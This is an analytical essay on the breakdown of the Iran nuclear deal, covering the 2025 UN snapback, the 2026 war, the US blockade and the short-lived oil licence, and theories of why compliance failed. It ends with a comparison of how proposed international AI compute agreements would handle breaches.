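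Iran had threatened to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and one member of parliament said approving this would take "only 24 hours". President Masoud Pezeshkian announced on 26 September that Iran would stay in the treaty. But Iran said it would suspend the Cairo agreement, and formally cancelled the agreement after the IAEA's board passed another critical resolution in November, according to Arms Control Today's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*. By carrying out their snapback threat, the E3 had lost the main concession the threat had produced. In November 2026 inspectors had still not returned to any of the sites bombed in June 2025, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), and the IAEA did not know exactly where the new Isfahan plant was.

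## What did the restored sanctions achieve?

The UN sanctions that returned on 27 September 2025 had little visible effect on the volume of Iran's oil exports, and they did not get inspectors back into the bombed nuclear sites. Exports collapsed only in the spring of 2026, when the US Navy blockaded Iran's ports during a war that the United States and Israel had begun on 28 February. The UN sanctions may have done more harm to Iran's currency and its remaining trade with Europe, but American sanctions had been damaging both since 2018.

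### Who applied them

Within two days the EU restored the main economic sanctions it had lifted in 2016. European firms could no longer buy Iranian oil, and the EU froze the assets of Iran's central bank. Britain restored sanctions too, and Japan and Turkey froze the assets of people and firms on the old UN lists. The UN secretary-general had taken no action on the American claim of 2020, but this time acknowledged that the sanctions were back. France reminded the Security Council of this a year later, according to Anadolu's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026).

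Russia and China refused to apply the sanctions. They regard the E3's notice as void, so in their view Resolution 2231 expired on schedule on 18 October 2025, ending the last UN restrictions on Iran's nuclear programme. Russia told the Council in September 2026 that the Council had finished considering the Iranian nuclear issue and no longer had the item on its agenda. On that view, the Council has no sanctions committee to run and no reason to meet on the subject. Western governments reply that the notice was valid, and the restored resolutions have no expiry date.

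Under the restored sanctions, a Polish customs officer who finds missile parts bound for Iran must stop them. In Beijing's view, a Chinese officer has no UN duty to do so, though Chinese export controls may still apply. This split over the sanctions mattered because China was by far Iran's largest oil customer and Russia was its most likely supplier of modern weapons.

### Oil and the rial in late 2025

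The restored UN sanctions could affect Iran's oil trade only indirectly, for example by making insurers and ports more cautious, because the resolutions do not ban the purchase of Iranian oil. The EU's sanctions do ban it, but European refiners had mostly stopped buying in 2018.

Iran exported 2.15 million barrels of oil a day in October 2025 and 2.06 million in November, according to FDD's *Iran’s Oil Exports Remained Near Peak in November* (2025), which used figures from the tracking company TankerTrackers. All the crude exported in November went to China. Middle East Forum's *Iran Increases Floating Oil Storage Amid Difficulty in Deliveries to China* objects that FDD counted oil loaded in Iran, and that the amount unloaded at Chinese ports had fallen. Iranian oil stored at sea more than doubled between late August and early November, to over 36 million barrels. It therefore grew by at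 least 18 million barrels in about ten weeks, or roughly 250,000 a day. That was about an eighth of the nearly 2 million barrels a day Iran was loading, so Iran still sold most of its oil.

It is hard to attribute that delay to the UN sanctions, because the oil began to pile up before they returned and the United States was also penalising Chinese refineries and terminals that handled Iranian cargoes. The figures are also uncertain. The US Energy Information Administration warns that ships carrying Iranian oil transfer cargoes at sea, change flags and switch off their transponders, according to bne IntelliNews' *Iranian oil continued reaching customers despite sanctions, EIA data shows*.

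The rial reacted more clearly. It fell to a record low of about 1.1 million to the dollar as the sanctions returned, and to about 1.4 million in late December, when protests broke out. But it had been losing value for years, and Iranians who bought dollars that autumn also had reason to fear another war.

The return of UN sanctions in late 2025 was close to a test of what they add, since American sanctions were already in force. The volume of Iran's oil exports barely changed, which suggests the UN sanctions added little to the pressure on oil. They may have forced Iran to accept lower prices, or blocked purchases of weapons and nuclear equipment, but there are no comparable public figures for either. Laudati and Pesaran's newspaper index for earlier years would not help much, because it counts reports about all sanctions together.

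### War and a naval blockade

In November 2025, Iran cancelled the Cairo agreement on inspections. It still let inspectors into some undamaged sites, such as the Bushehr reactor, but kept them out of the bombed ones and did not send the IAEA an updated account of its uranium.

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. Gibson Dunn's client alert *The U.S.-Iran Memorandum of Understanding* (2026) reports that officials gave changing reasons, including preventing a nuclear weapon, weakening Iran's armed forces and putting pressure on its government. The two countries struck thousands of targets in six weeks, and Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) reports that the war damaged nuclear sites again. Iran fired on American bases, Israel and all six Arab monarchies of the Gulf. On 4 March its Revolutionary Guard declared the closure of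 the Strait of Hormuz, which normally carries about a quarter of the world's seaborne oil. Pakistan brokered a ceasefire in April, but some fighting continued, and the United States began a naval blockade of Iran in the middle of the month.

The blockade did what sanctions had not. *With US sanctions temporarily lifted, is Iranian crude back on the menu?* (de Kruijf and O'Connor, 2026) and *US waiver throws Iran oil exports a lifeline after five-year low* (The National, 2026) both use estimates from the tracking company Kpler. *Blockade succeeds where sanctions failed* (Al-Monitor, 2026) adds figures for a second blockade, which began in mid-July.

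| Period | Pressure on Iran's oil | Million barrels a day |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 to January 2026 | American, EU and UN sanctions | About 1.5 exported |
| February 2026 | The same | 2.2 exported |
| May 2026 | Sanctions and the first blockade | 0.33 exported |
| August 2026 | Sanctions and the second blockade | 0.22 to 0.26 loaded |

An analyst at Vortexa, another tracking company, said that some Iranian crude left through the strait every month even in 2019 and 2020, when American sanctions were harshest. From 14 July 2026 into September, the trackers found no Iranian crude passing through the strait to China.

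The war also gave Iran a way to harm the United States that it had lacked in 2018. Closing the strait raised energy prices around the world, and by June the most valuable thing Iran could offer was to reopen it.

### Staged relief for staged conduct

President Trump and President Pezeshkian signed a memorandum of understanding on 17 June 2026. It has fourteen paragraphs, compared with about 150 pages for the 2015 deal. Axios's *Full text of U.S.-Iran memorandum of understanding* (2026) is a transcript of an official reading the memorandum to reporters, so some of the wording may be inexact.

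| Stage | Iran | United States |
|---|---|---|
| On signing | Use "best efforts" to let ships pass safely, without charge for 60 days | Begin lifting the blockade; issue waivers for oil sales |
| Within 30 days | Clear mines and restore traffic through the strait | End the blockade fully |
| During 60 days of talks | Leave the nuclear programme as it was | Impose no new sanctions and send no more forces to the region |
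| Final deal | Dispose of its enriched uranium, at least by diluting it in Iran under IAEA supervision | End all sanctions on an agreed schedule; help to arrange at least $300 billion for reconstruction |

The blockade would ease in proportion to the pre-war traffic that Iran restored in the strait. If Iran let half of the usual ships through, the United States would presumably have allowed about half of Iran's own trade. A rule like this lets each side respond to a partial failure with a partial penalty, which was impossible under snapback. But the text did not specify who would count the ships.

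The nuclear exchange came later. Iran had to cut its nuclear programme before it got relief in 2016, but the 2026 memorandum required only that it leave the programme unchanged during the talks. A senior American official said that the wider sanctions relief depended on how far Iran met its nuclear commitments, according to the Irish Examiner's *US-Iran deal takeaways*. Members of both American parties criticised the early oil relief and the vague nuclear terms as a win for Iran (Arms Control Association's *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks*). The critics had a point about the order, but Iran first gave up its control of the strait, which was the more urgent problem for Washington in June.

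The two governments also disagreed about what Iran had promised. When the US Treasury authorised the oil sales, it announced that Iran had committed to open transit through the strait and to IAEA inspections (L'Orient Today's *US authorizes Iranian oil sales amid talks on final peace deal*). Iranian officials denied making any new commitment on inspections (Enerdata's *US authorises 60-day waiver enabling Iranian crude oil exports*, 2026). The transcribed memorandum supports Iran on this point, since it gives the IAEA only the task of supervising the dilution of uranium under a final deal. It also provided for a body to monitor compliance, but the two sides had not yet set it up.

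### Fifteen days of legal oil sales

The Treasury's sanctions office, OFAC, signed the oil licence on 21 June and published it the next day. OFAC's *General License X* (2026) let anyone produce, ship and sell Iranian oil until 21 August, with a few exceptions such as firms in North Korea and Cuba. It covered oil from sanctioned producers and cargoes on sanctioned tankers. Buyers could pay Iran in dollars and import the oil into the United States. In these respects it went further than the 2016 relief, which kept Iran out of the dollar system.

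The licence was also far less secure. The memorandum committed the United States to issue oil waivers "until the termination of sanctions", but the Treasury issued one for only 60 days. On 6 July Iran resumed attacks on ships using a route along the coast of Oman, according to *US revokes authorization to buy Iranian oil* (Gugarats, 2026). The next day the Treasury revoked the licence, and the United States launched new strikes on Iran. The blockade was back in place by 14 July.

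OFAC's *General License X1* (2026), which replaced the first licence, gave buyers until 17 July to finish existing business and immediately barred new purchases and loadings. Any payment owed to a sanctioned party had to go into a blocked account in the United States. A refinery that signed a contract on the first day, 22 June, and expected its oil in 30 days would have missed the deadline by five days. If the oil arrived in time but the refinery had not yet paid a sanctioned Iranian seller, the seller would have lost the oil and the use of the money.

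| | Relief under the 2015 deal | Licence of June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Iran's first step | Nuclear cuts that took about three months | Signing, and starting to reopen the strait |
| Who confirmed that step | The IAEA | No outside body |
| Time until the United States withdrew the relief | Nearly 28 months | 15 days |
| Time allowed to finish existing business | 90 or 180 days | 10 days |
| Payment for oil already delivered | To Iran, outside the American financial system | Into a blocked account, if the seller was under sanctions |
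| Oil income | $49.8 billion in 2016/17 and $63.7 billion in 2017/18, including gas | About $5 billion to $6 billion in four weeks |

The United States could therefore withdraw the 2026 relief much faster than any state could use snapback, which took at least 30 days. The Treasury could also have restored the relief with another signature, whereas lifting the UN sanctions again would need a Security Council vote. However, relief that can end overnight would deter investors even more than the renewable waivers of 2016 had.

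### How much was the licence worth?

The Jerusalem Post cites a Wall Street Journal estimate that Iran exported about 70 million barrels of oil, worth $5 billion to $6 billion, while the blockade was suspended. The Washington Examiner's *Iran shipped $6 billion worth of oil products before US blockade* (2026) gives a TankerTrackers estimate of over 80 million barrels. That would be about 3 million a day, well above Iran's pre-war exports, so much of it must have been oil that Iran had already produced but could not ship during the first blockade. Iran's oil minister, Mohsen Paknejad, claimed sales of $6.5 billion during the ceasefire, partly from about 100 million barrels in storage, and $11.5 billion during the war.

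Most of this value probably came from lifting the blockade. De Kruijf and O'Connor observe that exports began to recover almost as soon as the ships could move. Iran had also sold oil to China for years without a licence. The licence mainly raised the price Iran received. According to S&P Global, it brought in more buyers, which eroded the discounts China's independent refiners had been getting. If it raised the price by $5 a barrel on 70 million barrels, it earned Iran an extra $350 million, a small share of the total.

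De Kruijf and O'Connor doubted that banks, insurers and shipping companies would return to Iran within 60 days. EU and British sanctions still applied, the Revolutionary Guard was still under terrorism sanctions, and American banks wanted clear guidance before handling dollar payments. When Indian refiners bought about 4 million barrels of Iranian crude in April 2026 under an earlier, narrower American waiver, they reportedly paid in Chinese yuan through a bank's Shanghai branch. The fear that had kept large banks away after 2016 was stronger in 2026, and the Treasury's actions two weeks later justified it.

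The larger promises would have been harder to keep. As in 2016, the president could revoke executive orders himself but could waive most sanctions laws only for limited periods. Gibson Dunn points out that two laws passed in 2024 let him end their penalties permanently only if he certifies that Iran has stopped supporting terrorism and dismantled its ballistic missiles and any nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. The memorandum did not mention missiles. Congress would probably also have reviewed a final deal under the law that let it review the 2015 one.

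Washington could not end the UN sanctions on its own either. Britain and France, which had helped restore them and had not signed the memorandum, could veto a resolution lifting them. The 2015 deal avoided this problem because every permanent member of the Security Council took part in it.

The talks did not recover quickly. In late July, mediators from Qatar and Pakistan reported progress towards new negotiations (Magdy and Becatoros 2026, *U.S. and Iran edge toward talks as Hormuz shipping hits three-week low*). American and Iranian officials had indirect contact in New York on 21 September, but diplomacy was still stalled in October, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026).

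### The IAEA's report to the Security Council

On 9 September 2026 the IAEA's board voted to report Iran to the Security Council for breaking its safeguards agreement. The vote was 23 to 3, with Russia, China and Niger against and eight members abstaining. The Arms Control Association dates the finding behind the report to June 2026 and attributes it to Iran's refusal to let inspectors into the bombed sites or account for its nuclear material. IAEA documents show that the board had made an earlier finding on 12 June 2025, but did not report it to the Council at the time.

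A similar report in 2006 led to binding UN demands and then to sanctions. Russia and China voted for those measures, but in 2026 they joined Iran in stating that the board's decision had no legal basis. The Council was therefore unlikely to act. The 2025 snapback could restore old resolutions over Russian and Chinese objections, but it gave Western governments no way to adopt a new one.

Iran's ambassador to the IAEA, Reza Najafi, told the board that the attacks had made safe access to the sites "materially impossible". Unexploded bombs and collapsed tunnels could well delay an inspection, but they do not explain why Iran gave no updated report on its uranium. President Pezeshkian said on 24 September that Iran would accept verification as part of a diplomatic agreement. Iran was thus holding back inspections to use in negotiations, as it had before snapback in 2025.

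In November the IAEA lowered its request, asking Iran to consider "incremental steps" towards inspections (Hürriyet Daily News, *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*). It was "increasingly concerned" about the uninspected enrichment plant at Isfahan (Reuters). On 19 November the United States and the E3 accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*). After fourteen months of restored UN sanctions, Iran had not met the E3's conditions on inspections and enriched uranium. It did negotiate with the United States, the E3's other condition, but only after a war.

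### The expert panel that had no experts

Resolution 1929 of 2010 created a panel of experts to investigate breaches of the sanctions. The panel's first mandate lasted a year, and the Council used to renew it annually. When the resolution came back into force on 27 September 2025, the one-year mandate started again, so it would end on 26 September 2026.

The Council never appointed anyone to the restored panel, because its members had to agree on the experts by consensus (Nichols, 2026, *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran*). The sanctions dispute also disrupted work unrelated to Iran. By August 2026 the Council had still not agreed on who would lead its committees that year, a record delay (Massoud, 2026, *Iran sanctions dispute paralyses UN Security Council in record eight-month deadlock*).

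On 17 September the United States asked the Council to extend the panel's mandate. Russia objected that the subject was no longer on the agenda, but the meeting went ahead under France's presidency. Eleven members voted for the extension, Pakistan and Somalia abstained, and Russia and China vetoed it. A year earlier, the sanctions had returned even though only nine members voted against continuing Iran's relief. The Western side had more votes in 2026 but lost, because the reversed vote applied to the return of the sanctions and not to the renewal of the panel, which followed the ordinary rules. The drafters of Resolution 2231 could have let a restored panel continue until the Council voted to end it.

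The veto changed little in practice because the panel had no members, but it removed the prospect of official UN reports on Iran's arms trade and nuclear purchases. The American delegation accused Russia and China of suppressing evidence about their own activities. Without a panel, outsiders have less evidence for testing that accusation or judging whether the arms embargo is working.

Russia and China also opposed reviving the Council's sanctions committee on Iran (Massoud (2026), in *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee*). After the veto, the United States decided to focus on getting the committee a chair and updating its lists of sanctioned people and firms. By 1 October it was also proposing a new multilateral body to monitor the sanctions, according to Massoud (2026), in *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions*.

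Governments have recently set up sanctions monitoring without the Council's approval. After Russia vetoed the renewal of the UN's expert panel on North Korea in March 2024, eleven governments formed their own monitoring team that October. A similar group could publish what its members know about shipments to Iran, and no other state could veto its work. But its members would all be governments that already enforce the sanctions, and Russia and China would not be obliged to answer its questions.

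## Why did the deal break down?

The deal failed in stages, and an explanation that fits one stage may not fit another. The United States left in May 2018, while Iran was keeping its commitments. Iran began to exceed the limits in 2019, talks on restoring the deal failed in 2022, and the E3 brought back the UN sanctions in 2025. Different officials and scholars blame the lack of any penalty for the United States, the weak legal backing for its promises, the deal's narrow scope and expiry dates, the small economic benefits for Iran, and the bluntness of snapback.

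### A penalty for one side only

Rosaleen Carroll argues in the Stimson Center's *An Acute Power Imbalance Helped Doom the Iran Nuclear Deal* (2024) that the deal "provided no real consequences for U.S. withdrawal", while Iran's losses from renewed sanctions were devastating. Federica Mogherini, who coordinated the final talks as the EU's foreign policy chief, and her co-author Shah make a similar case in *How to End the Iran Crisis* (2026). They point out that Iran made its largest concessions early and had not yet received the full economic benefit when Washington pulled out.

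If they are right, the United States should have been able to leave without losing much, and Iran should have complied for as long as it had something to lose. The record fits both expectations. The United States gave up its vote in the Joint Commission and, as it turned out, its right to use snapback, but neither loss deterred it. An order for 80 Boeing aircraft gave a large American company a stake in the deal, but that did not save it either. Iran kept to the limits for a year and began to abandon them in May 2019, the month the American oil exemptions ended. It soon lost most of its oil trade, which left little for further sanctions to threaten. The E3 could use snapback throughout, but this did not stop Iran, because the threat of losing relief worked only while Iran was getting some.

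Pauly (2024), in *Damned If They Do, Damned If They Don't*, uses the Iran talks to study what he calls the assurance dilemma. A government that threatens another must also convince it that compliance will prevent the punishment. Pauly's book chapter *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage* adds that steps that make a threat more credible tend to weaken this assurance. The American waivers are a good example, because whatever made the sanctions quick to restore also made the relief hard to trust.

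Richard Nephew (2018), who led the American side on sanctions in 2013 and 2014, reached a similar conclusion from experience in *The Hard Part*. He thinks sanctions work because the government that imposes them can also lift them, and that they become much less useful once the target decides that nothing it does will end them.

Iran's later conduct supports this. When talks on restoring the deal were about to resume in late 2021, much of the discussion concerned Iran's demand for guarantees of sanctions relief, according to Responsible Statecraft's *Sharp relief* (2021). President Biden could not give a guarantee that would bind his successor. Manara Magazine (2026) uses James Fearon's theory of bargaining between states to explain the difficulty: once a government has reversed one commitment, its next assurance is much less credible.

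Mogherini and Shah propose correcting the imbalance with joint projects that no party could abandon without significant loss. They cite the work on modernising Iran's reactors, which continued for years after the American withdrawal. But the redesign at Arak also depended on American waivers, which the Trump administration ended in 2020. China and Britain had a share in the project and reason to keep it going, but the United States had given up its share when it left the deal.

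### One president's promise

The deal "lacked a durable domestic constituency" in the United States, in the words of the Council on Foreign Relations' *The End of Nuclear Diplomacy*. Carroll cites a survey taken just after the deal was announced in which 33 percent of Americans approved and 45 percent disapproved. The 2015 review law also gave opponents regular chances to reopen the question by requiring the president to certify Iran's compliance every 90 days. The law's conditions were broader than the deal's, so a president could refuse to certify without showing that Iran had broken any of the deal's limits.

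On this account, a single president should have been able to end American participation, and Trump did so with a memorandum. He had already declined to certify the deal in October 2017, which allowed Congress to restore the sanctions by a fast-track vote. A commentary from the Carnegie Endowment expressed concern that policy on Iran would become "hostage to fickle domestic politics and arcane congressional procedures". More surprisingly, Congress let the deadline pass without restoring the sanctions, even though Trump's party held both houses. If the president had needed a vote in Congress to leave, the United States might therefore have stayed in the deal for some time longer.

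It is much less clear that ratification would have done so. The Trump administration also left two arms control agreements that the Senate had approved: the treaty banning intermediate-range missiles in 2019 and the Open Skies Treaty, on observation flights, in 2020. According to Mogherini and Shah, Iranian leaders believe Washington can easily repudiate even ratified treaties. Repealing the sanctions laws would have been a stronger commitment, but a president could still have imposed similar penalties by emergency order.

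Obama could not have obtained the Senate's consent to the deal, since that takes a two-thirds majority and most senators opposed it. This opposition was largely why the deal lacked legal backing. Trump could leave so quickly because that backing was missing, and leaving was popular in his party because of the same opposition.

### Too narrow and too short

The Trump administration and the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD) argued that the deal would collapse under its own terms, because its limits expired and it did not cover Iran's missiles or the armed groups it backs. *Seven Lessons From A Bad Iran Nuclear Deal* (2025), by the Vandenberg Coalition, a hawkish American policy group, calls a nuclear-armed Iran "not a flaw, but a feature" of the agreement. A 2026 Hoover Institution essay by Or Rabinowitz, who teaches international relations at the Hebrew University in Jerusalem, sets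 out when the limits were due to expire.

| From early | What Iran could have done if the deal had lasted |
|---|---|
| 2024 | Build up to 200 IR-6 and 200 IR-8 centrifuges a year, without rotors |
| 2026 | Build complete IR-6 and IR-8 machines at the same rate and store them under IAEA monitoring |
| 2027 | Start using the faster IR-2m and IR-4 machines to produce enriched uranium |
| 2029 | Run roughly 2,500 to 3,500 of those machines |
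| 2031 | Exceed 3.67 percent enrichment and 300 kilograms, and enrich at Fordow |

Rabinowitz adds that after 2031 Iran could have claimed to need uranium enriched to 90 percent for submarine fuel, a use the Non-Proliferation Treaty does not forbid. This was a weakness in the deal, although some of its monitoring would have continued for up to 25 years.

The expiry dates cannot have driven Iran out, however, because Iran exceeded the deal's limits in 2019, before any of the nuclear restrictions in the table had begun to ease. Trump did cite the dates among his reasons for leaving, but his hostility came before them. Rabinowitz notes that he had called the 2013 interim deal "rotten", and that deal contained none of these dates.

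Trump's administration looked for a remedy that would have kept the deal. According to the Washington Institute, it wanted new legislation from Congress and a supplementary agreement with the Europeans, and did not seek to renegotiate with Iran. Trump withdrew from the deal before his administration had obtained the legislation or the agreement.

The critics' argument also implies that a wider, longer-lasting agreement was available to a government that pressed hard enough. *Easier Said than Done* (Nephew, 2024) points out that two and a half years of "maximum pressure", the Trump administration's name for its sanctions campaign, did not produce one. Former Trump officials replied that the policy needed more time. Even after more time, two bombing campaigns and a naval blockade, the memorandum of June 2026 did not mention missiles and only froze the nuclear programme during the talks. Crisis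 Group had predicted early in Trump's first term that Iran would "demand more relief for more concessions", but the deal's critics mostly thought Iran had already received too much.

Nephew (2026), in *What the Next Iran Deal Can Learn from the JPOA*, argues that the memorandum covered too many subjects, including the war in Lebanon, the Strait of Hormuz, reconstruction and every American sanction. He helped negotiate the 2013 interim deal, whose negotiators decided early that they could not settle even the nuclear dispute in one agreement. They let Iran draw $700 million a month from its frozen oil revenue and treated payment delays as technical problems. The interim deal lasted two years, until the full deal took effect, whereas the 2026 oil licence lasted fifteen days. This comparison cannot show that narrow agreements last longer, because in 2026 a war had just ended and neither side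 trusted the other. But it gives the critics little reason to think that a wider agreement would have survived longer.

They were right that the subjects left out of the deal could damage it. Iran's missile tests led to new American sanctions in early 2017, which worried banks. Tabaar (2025), in *An Obituary for the JCPOA*, reports that allies of Hassan Rouhani, Iran's president from 2013 to 2021, accuse his hardline rivals of using such tests to sabotage the agreement. An expiry date also prompted the E3 to act in 2025, because they were about to lose snapback.

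### Too little benefit for Iran

Iranian officials say the deal never delivered the benefits it promised. Former foreign minister Mohammad Javad Zarif, in an article republished by Iran's Foreign Ministry (2024), wrote that the West would have to take political, legislative and investment measures so that Iran could benefit "as was promised". Nephew's *Six Months Later Assessing the Implementation of the Iran Nuclear Deal* (Center on Global Energy Policy, 2016) made a milder version of the point, finding that the nuclear steps had gone largely to plan but sanctions relief had not. Nephew attributed the delay in relief as much to the remaining sanctions as to causes inside Iran.

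The weakness of the sanctions relief explains little about why the deal broke down in 2018. Iran's support for the deal did not weaken much before that May, and Iran did little to cut corners. Iranians re-elected Rouhani over the conservative Ebrahim Raisi in May 2017, sixteen months into the relief, and the IAEA kept reporting that Iran was within the limits. Raisi won the presidency in 2021, after the American sanctions had returned, although the authorities had barred most moderate candidates from that election. The weak relief does help explain why Iran was a reluctant partner in the later talks, since few Iranian firms or workers had gained enough to lobby for the deal's return.

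Larger benefits might not have won over the people who mattered most. According to Tabaar, the Supreme Leader, Ayatollah Khamenei, doubted from the start that Washington would meaningfully lift sanctions, and his allies in the Revolutionary Guard feared that the deal would strengthen Rouhani's camp at their expense. A trade boom would have eased Khamenei's doubt but increased the Guard's fear. Tabaar also finds signs that support for a nuclear weapon later grew among Iranians, who had once celebrated the deal in the streets as a way to improve relations with the United States.

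An article in The National Interest (2026) argues that sanctions relief of any kind would "fail to moderate the regime" and would pay for future threats to the United States. Iran did keep testing missiles and arming its allies while it had relief. But it had promised to limit its nuclear program, not to change its conduct abroad, and it kept to those limits for as long as the United States kept to the deal.

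Mogherini and Shah conclude that governments should deliver relief in future, since permitting trade was not enough. Nephew drew nearly the opposite lesson for North Korea in 38 North's *How to Structure Sanctions Relief in Any Future DPRK Deal* (2018). He argues that the United States should specify exactly which sanctions it will lift and make the other country responsible for the economic results, so that nobody can blame Washington for disappointing growth. This makes it easier to judge whether a promise has been kept. Delivering relief would do more for a government that must show its public some benefit, but it would require public money or guarantees for banks, which neither Washington nor the Europeans provided on any significant scale after 2016.

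### A penalty too large for small breaches

In July 2015 President Obama said that if Iran violated the deal, "all of these sanctions will snap back into place". John Kerry, his secretary of state, more carefully referred to a failure "in a material way". Both quotations appear in FDD's *Time Is Short to Trigger the Iran Nuclear Deal’s Snapback Mechanism* (2025), which complains that the sanctions were still "in limbo" ten years later despite Iran's prolonged breaches. FDD blames governments for not using the penalty, while Rome and Dugit-Gros, who compared snapback to an emergency stop button, put more of the blame on the penalty itself.

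If a penalty is too large for most breaches, governments can be expected to leave it unused while breaches accumulate, and to use it only when they have little left to protect. That describes the E3 from 2019 to 2025 quite well. Iran moved from 4.5 percent enrichment to 60 percent in under two years, and no single step seemed worth the loss of the remaining inspections. Nephew foresaw part of this problem in 2018, when he wrote that governments would first have to agree on what counted as cheating, and then on whether snapback was the right response in every case. He still recommended copying it for North Korea, partly because the Trump administration had not used it when leaving the deal, which might reassure others that Washington would not misuse it. In 2020 the same administration tried to use it, even though the United States was no longer in the deal.

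The E3 had reasons besides the size of the penalty not to use it. They blamed the United States for starting the crisis, and Iran had threatened to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty if the sanctions returned. Governments did use smaller penalties, with mixed results. In June 2020 the IAEA's board called on Iran to admit inspectors to two sites, and Iran agreed that August to let them in. In June 2022 the board criticised Iran again, and Iran removed the agency's cameras. The E3's refusal to lift their remaining sanctions in October 2023 had no visible effect on enrichment.

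Graded penalties would probably have needed some benefit to withdraw at each step, and after 2018 the Europeans had very little trade left to withhold. Between 2016 and 2018 there was enough trade for small penalties to hurt, but Iran gave the other governments hardly any cause to use them. Snapback's all-or-nothing design helps explain why the deal's decline went on for so long, but it did not start that decline.

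### If the United States had stayed

Most forecasts of what would have happened if the deal had survived come from people who had already taken a side in 2015. Joe Cirincione, a long-standing supporter of the deal, thinks there would have been "no need—or excuse—for war" (Cirincione (2026), in *When Did This War Really Start?*). Tikvah's *No, America Would Not Be Safer* (2026), published by a conservative Jewish educational foundation, argues instead that Iran would by now be enriching uranium and building missiles freely. It is right about missiles, because the UN limits on them ended in October 2023, but wrong about uranium, because the caps on enrichment level and stockpile ran until January 2031.

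Amy Sherman (2025), in *What was the Iran nuclear deal and why did Trump drop out?*, put the question to five specialists for the fact-checking site PolitiFact during the June 2025 war. Lisa Koch thought that if both sides had carried on as before, Iran would still have a monitored programme and no uranium close to weapons grade. Brendan Green stressed that the main limits were about to start expiring, after which Iran could legally have come close to being able to build a weapon. Matthew Kroenig, a critic of the deal, said the United States was better off without an agreement that was about to lapse, and that Iran's programme "may be gone by the end of the week". More than a year later, inspectors still could not say where Iran's uranium enriched to 60 percent was. Nephew thought that staying in the deal would have kept limits and inspections in place for several more years, leaving time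 to negotiate a longer agreement.

Several Israeli security officials valued the time the deal's limits gave them for military reasons. Rabinowitz reports that Tamir Pardo, a former Mossad head, called Israel's pressure for an American withdrawal a strategic mistake. Israel's armed forces were not ready to carry out a large strike on Iran alone until May 2023, five years after the United States left. Some of these officials also thought Europe could have used its trade with Iran to win an extension of the limits. But Europe's large banks had stayed away from Iran even before the American withdrawal, so Europe's leverage was probably smaller than they assumed.

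Even if the US had stayed in, the deal would have faced severe strain. A president who disliked it would have continued to threaten to leave every few months, which would have kept investors out. In October 2023 the US administration would have had to ask Congress to repeal the sanctions laws, one of which Congress had extended for ten years in 2016. If Congress had refused, Iran would have had a grievance just as war began in Gaza. Iran's drone sales to Russia had already soured its relations with Europe. Snapback would have expired in October 2025, shortly before the deal allowed Iran to start building complete advanced centrifuges.

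Steven Cook answers the title question of Foreign Policy's *Would We Be Better Off Today With the JCPOA?* (2026) with "sort of, kind of, but not necessarily". The evidence favors the deal more firmly on the narrower question of Iran's uranium. Even critics, in a 2022 Newsweek article republished by FDD, conceded that the deal had kept breakout time at one year, "at least temporarily". Under the agreed schedule, Iran at the end of 2026 would have been preparing to use its first faster centrifuges for production, with at most 300 kilograms of low-enriched uranium and inspectors at its plants every day. Instead, it had amassed 440.9 kilograms enriched to 60 percent by June 2025. The deal would probably have lasted several years past 2019, but it is hard to see it reaching 2031 without a new agreement on what came next.

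### Help, penalties and assurances

The managerial theory, which attributes most breaches to unclear rules or limited capacity, fits the first two years well. Iran quickly corrected its small excess of heavy water in 2016, and the Joint Commission settled how to count uranium in waste. Clearer rules, the theory's usual remedy, did not resolve the banks' reluctance to lend, although that too had looked like a managerial problem. The large European banks were more worried that policy would change than confused about what it currently allowed.

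Chayes and Chayes's account explains the American withdrawal in May 2018 less well. Trump understood the American commitments and could have kept them, but chose not to. Their remark that persistent breaches can point to a poor bargain fits better, since the deal matched Obama's view of American interests much more closely than Trump's.

The enforcement theory explains that moment better, since only Iran faced penalties and the United States, which could leave without punishment, left. Much heavier sanctions on Iran over the next few years led to more enrichment, which seems to count against the theory. *Why Deterrence and Compellence Failed Against Iran* attributes this partly to the regime passing much of the cost on to ordinary Iranians. But those sanctions also differed from the penalties in the theory. In the tariff model of Downs and colleagues, a country is punished only after it cheats,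 and the punishment can end. The United States punished Iran while Iran was complying, and in May 2018 it set out twelve demands for relief, including an end to all enrichment, which Iran had refused for more than a decade.

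## How do proposals for AI agreements deal with non-compliance?

Most proposals for an AI agreement would limit compute, the computing power that developers use to train a model. Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips, which are expensive and which only a few factories can make, so inspectors could count them much as the IAEA counted centrifuges. *The Closing Window* (2026) describes a typical package in which governments would ban training runs above a set size, monitor the chips in data centres, track new chips as they leave the factory, and restrict research that would let developers train the same model with less compute.

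Governments would want a way to enforce these limits because a country that stopped while its rival secretly continued could fall behind in a technology with military uses, perhaps before it learned of the breach.

Four proposals handle non-compliance differently. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) contains a full draft treaty, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt progress towards AI much smarter than humans. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) recommends a treaty that would pause a model only if evaluators found it too dangerous. Plan A, which the forecasters of the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, is a scenario in which the United States and China control AI jointly. One of its contributors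 explains it in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) examines how states would relax or leave an agreement.

| Proposal | Who judges a breach | Penalty | How quickly | If a country leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | The United States and China together | More monitoring, loss of AI hardware, sanctions; sabotage or military action as a last resort | 5 days to answer a complaint; no deadline for a ruling | 12 months' notice, during which it gives up its large chip clusters |
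| Scholefield and colleagues | AI safety institutes judge models; nobody judges governments | The home government pauses the model | No deadline | No provision |
| Plan A | Each of the two countries for itself | Destruction of the other's newer compute | As soon as one country acts | The same penalty |
| Finke | Left open | Sanctions or referral to the UN Security Council | No deadline | 4 months' notice |

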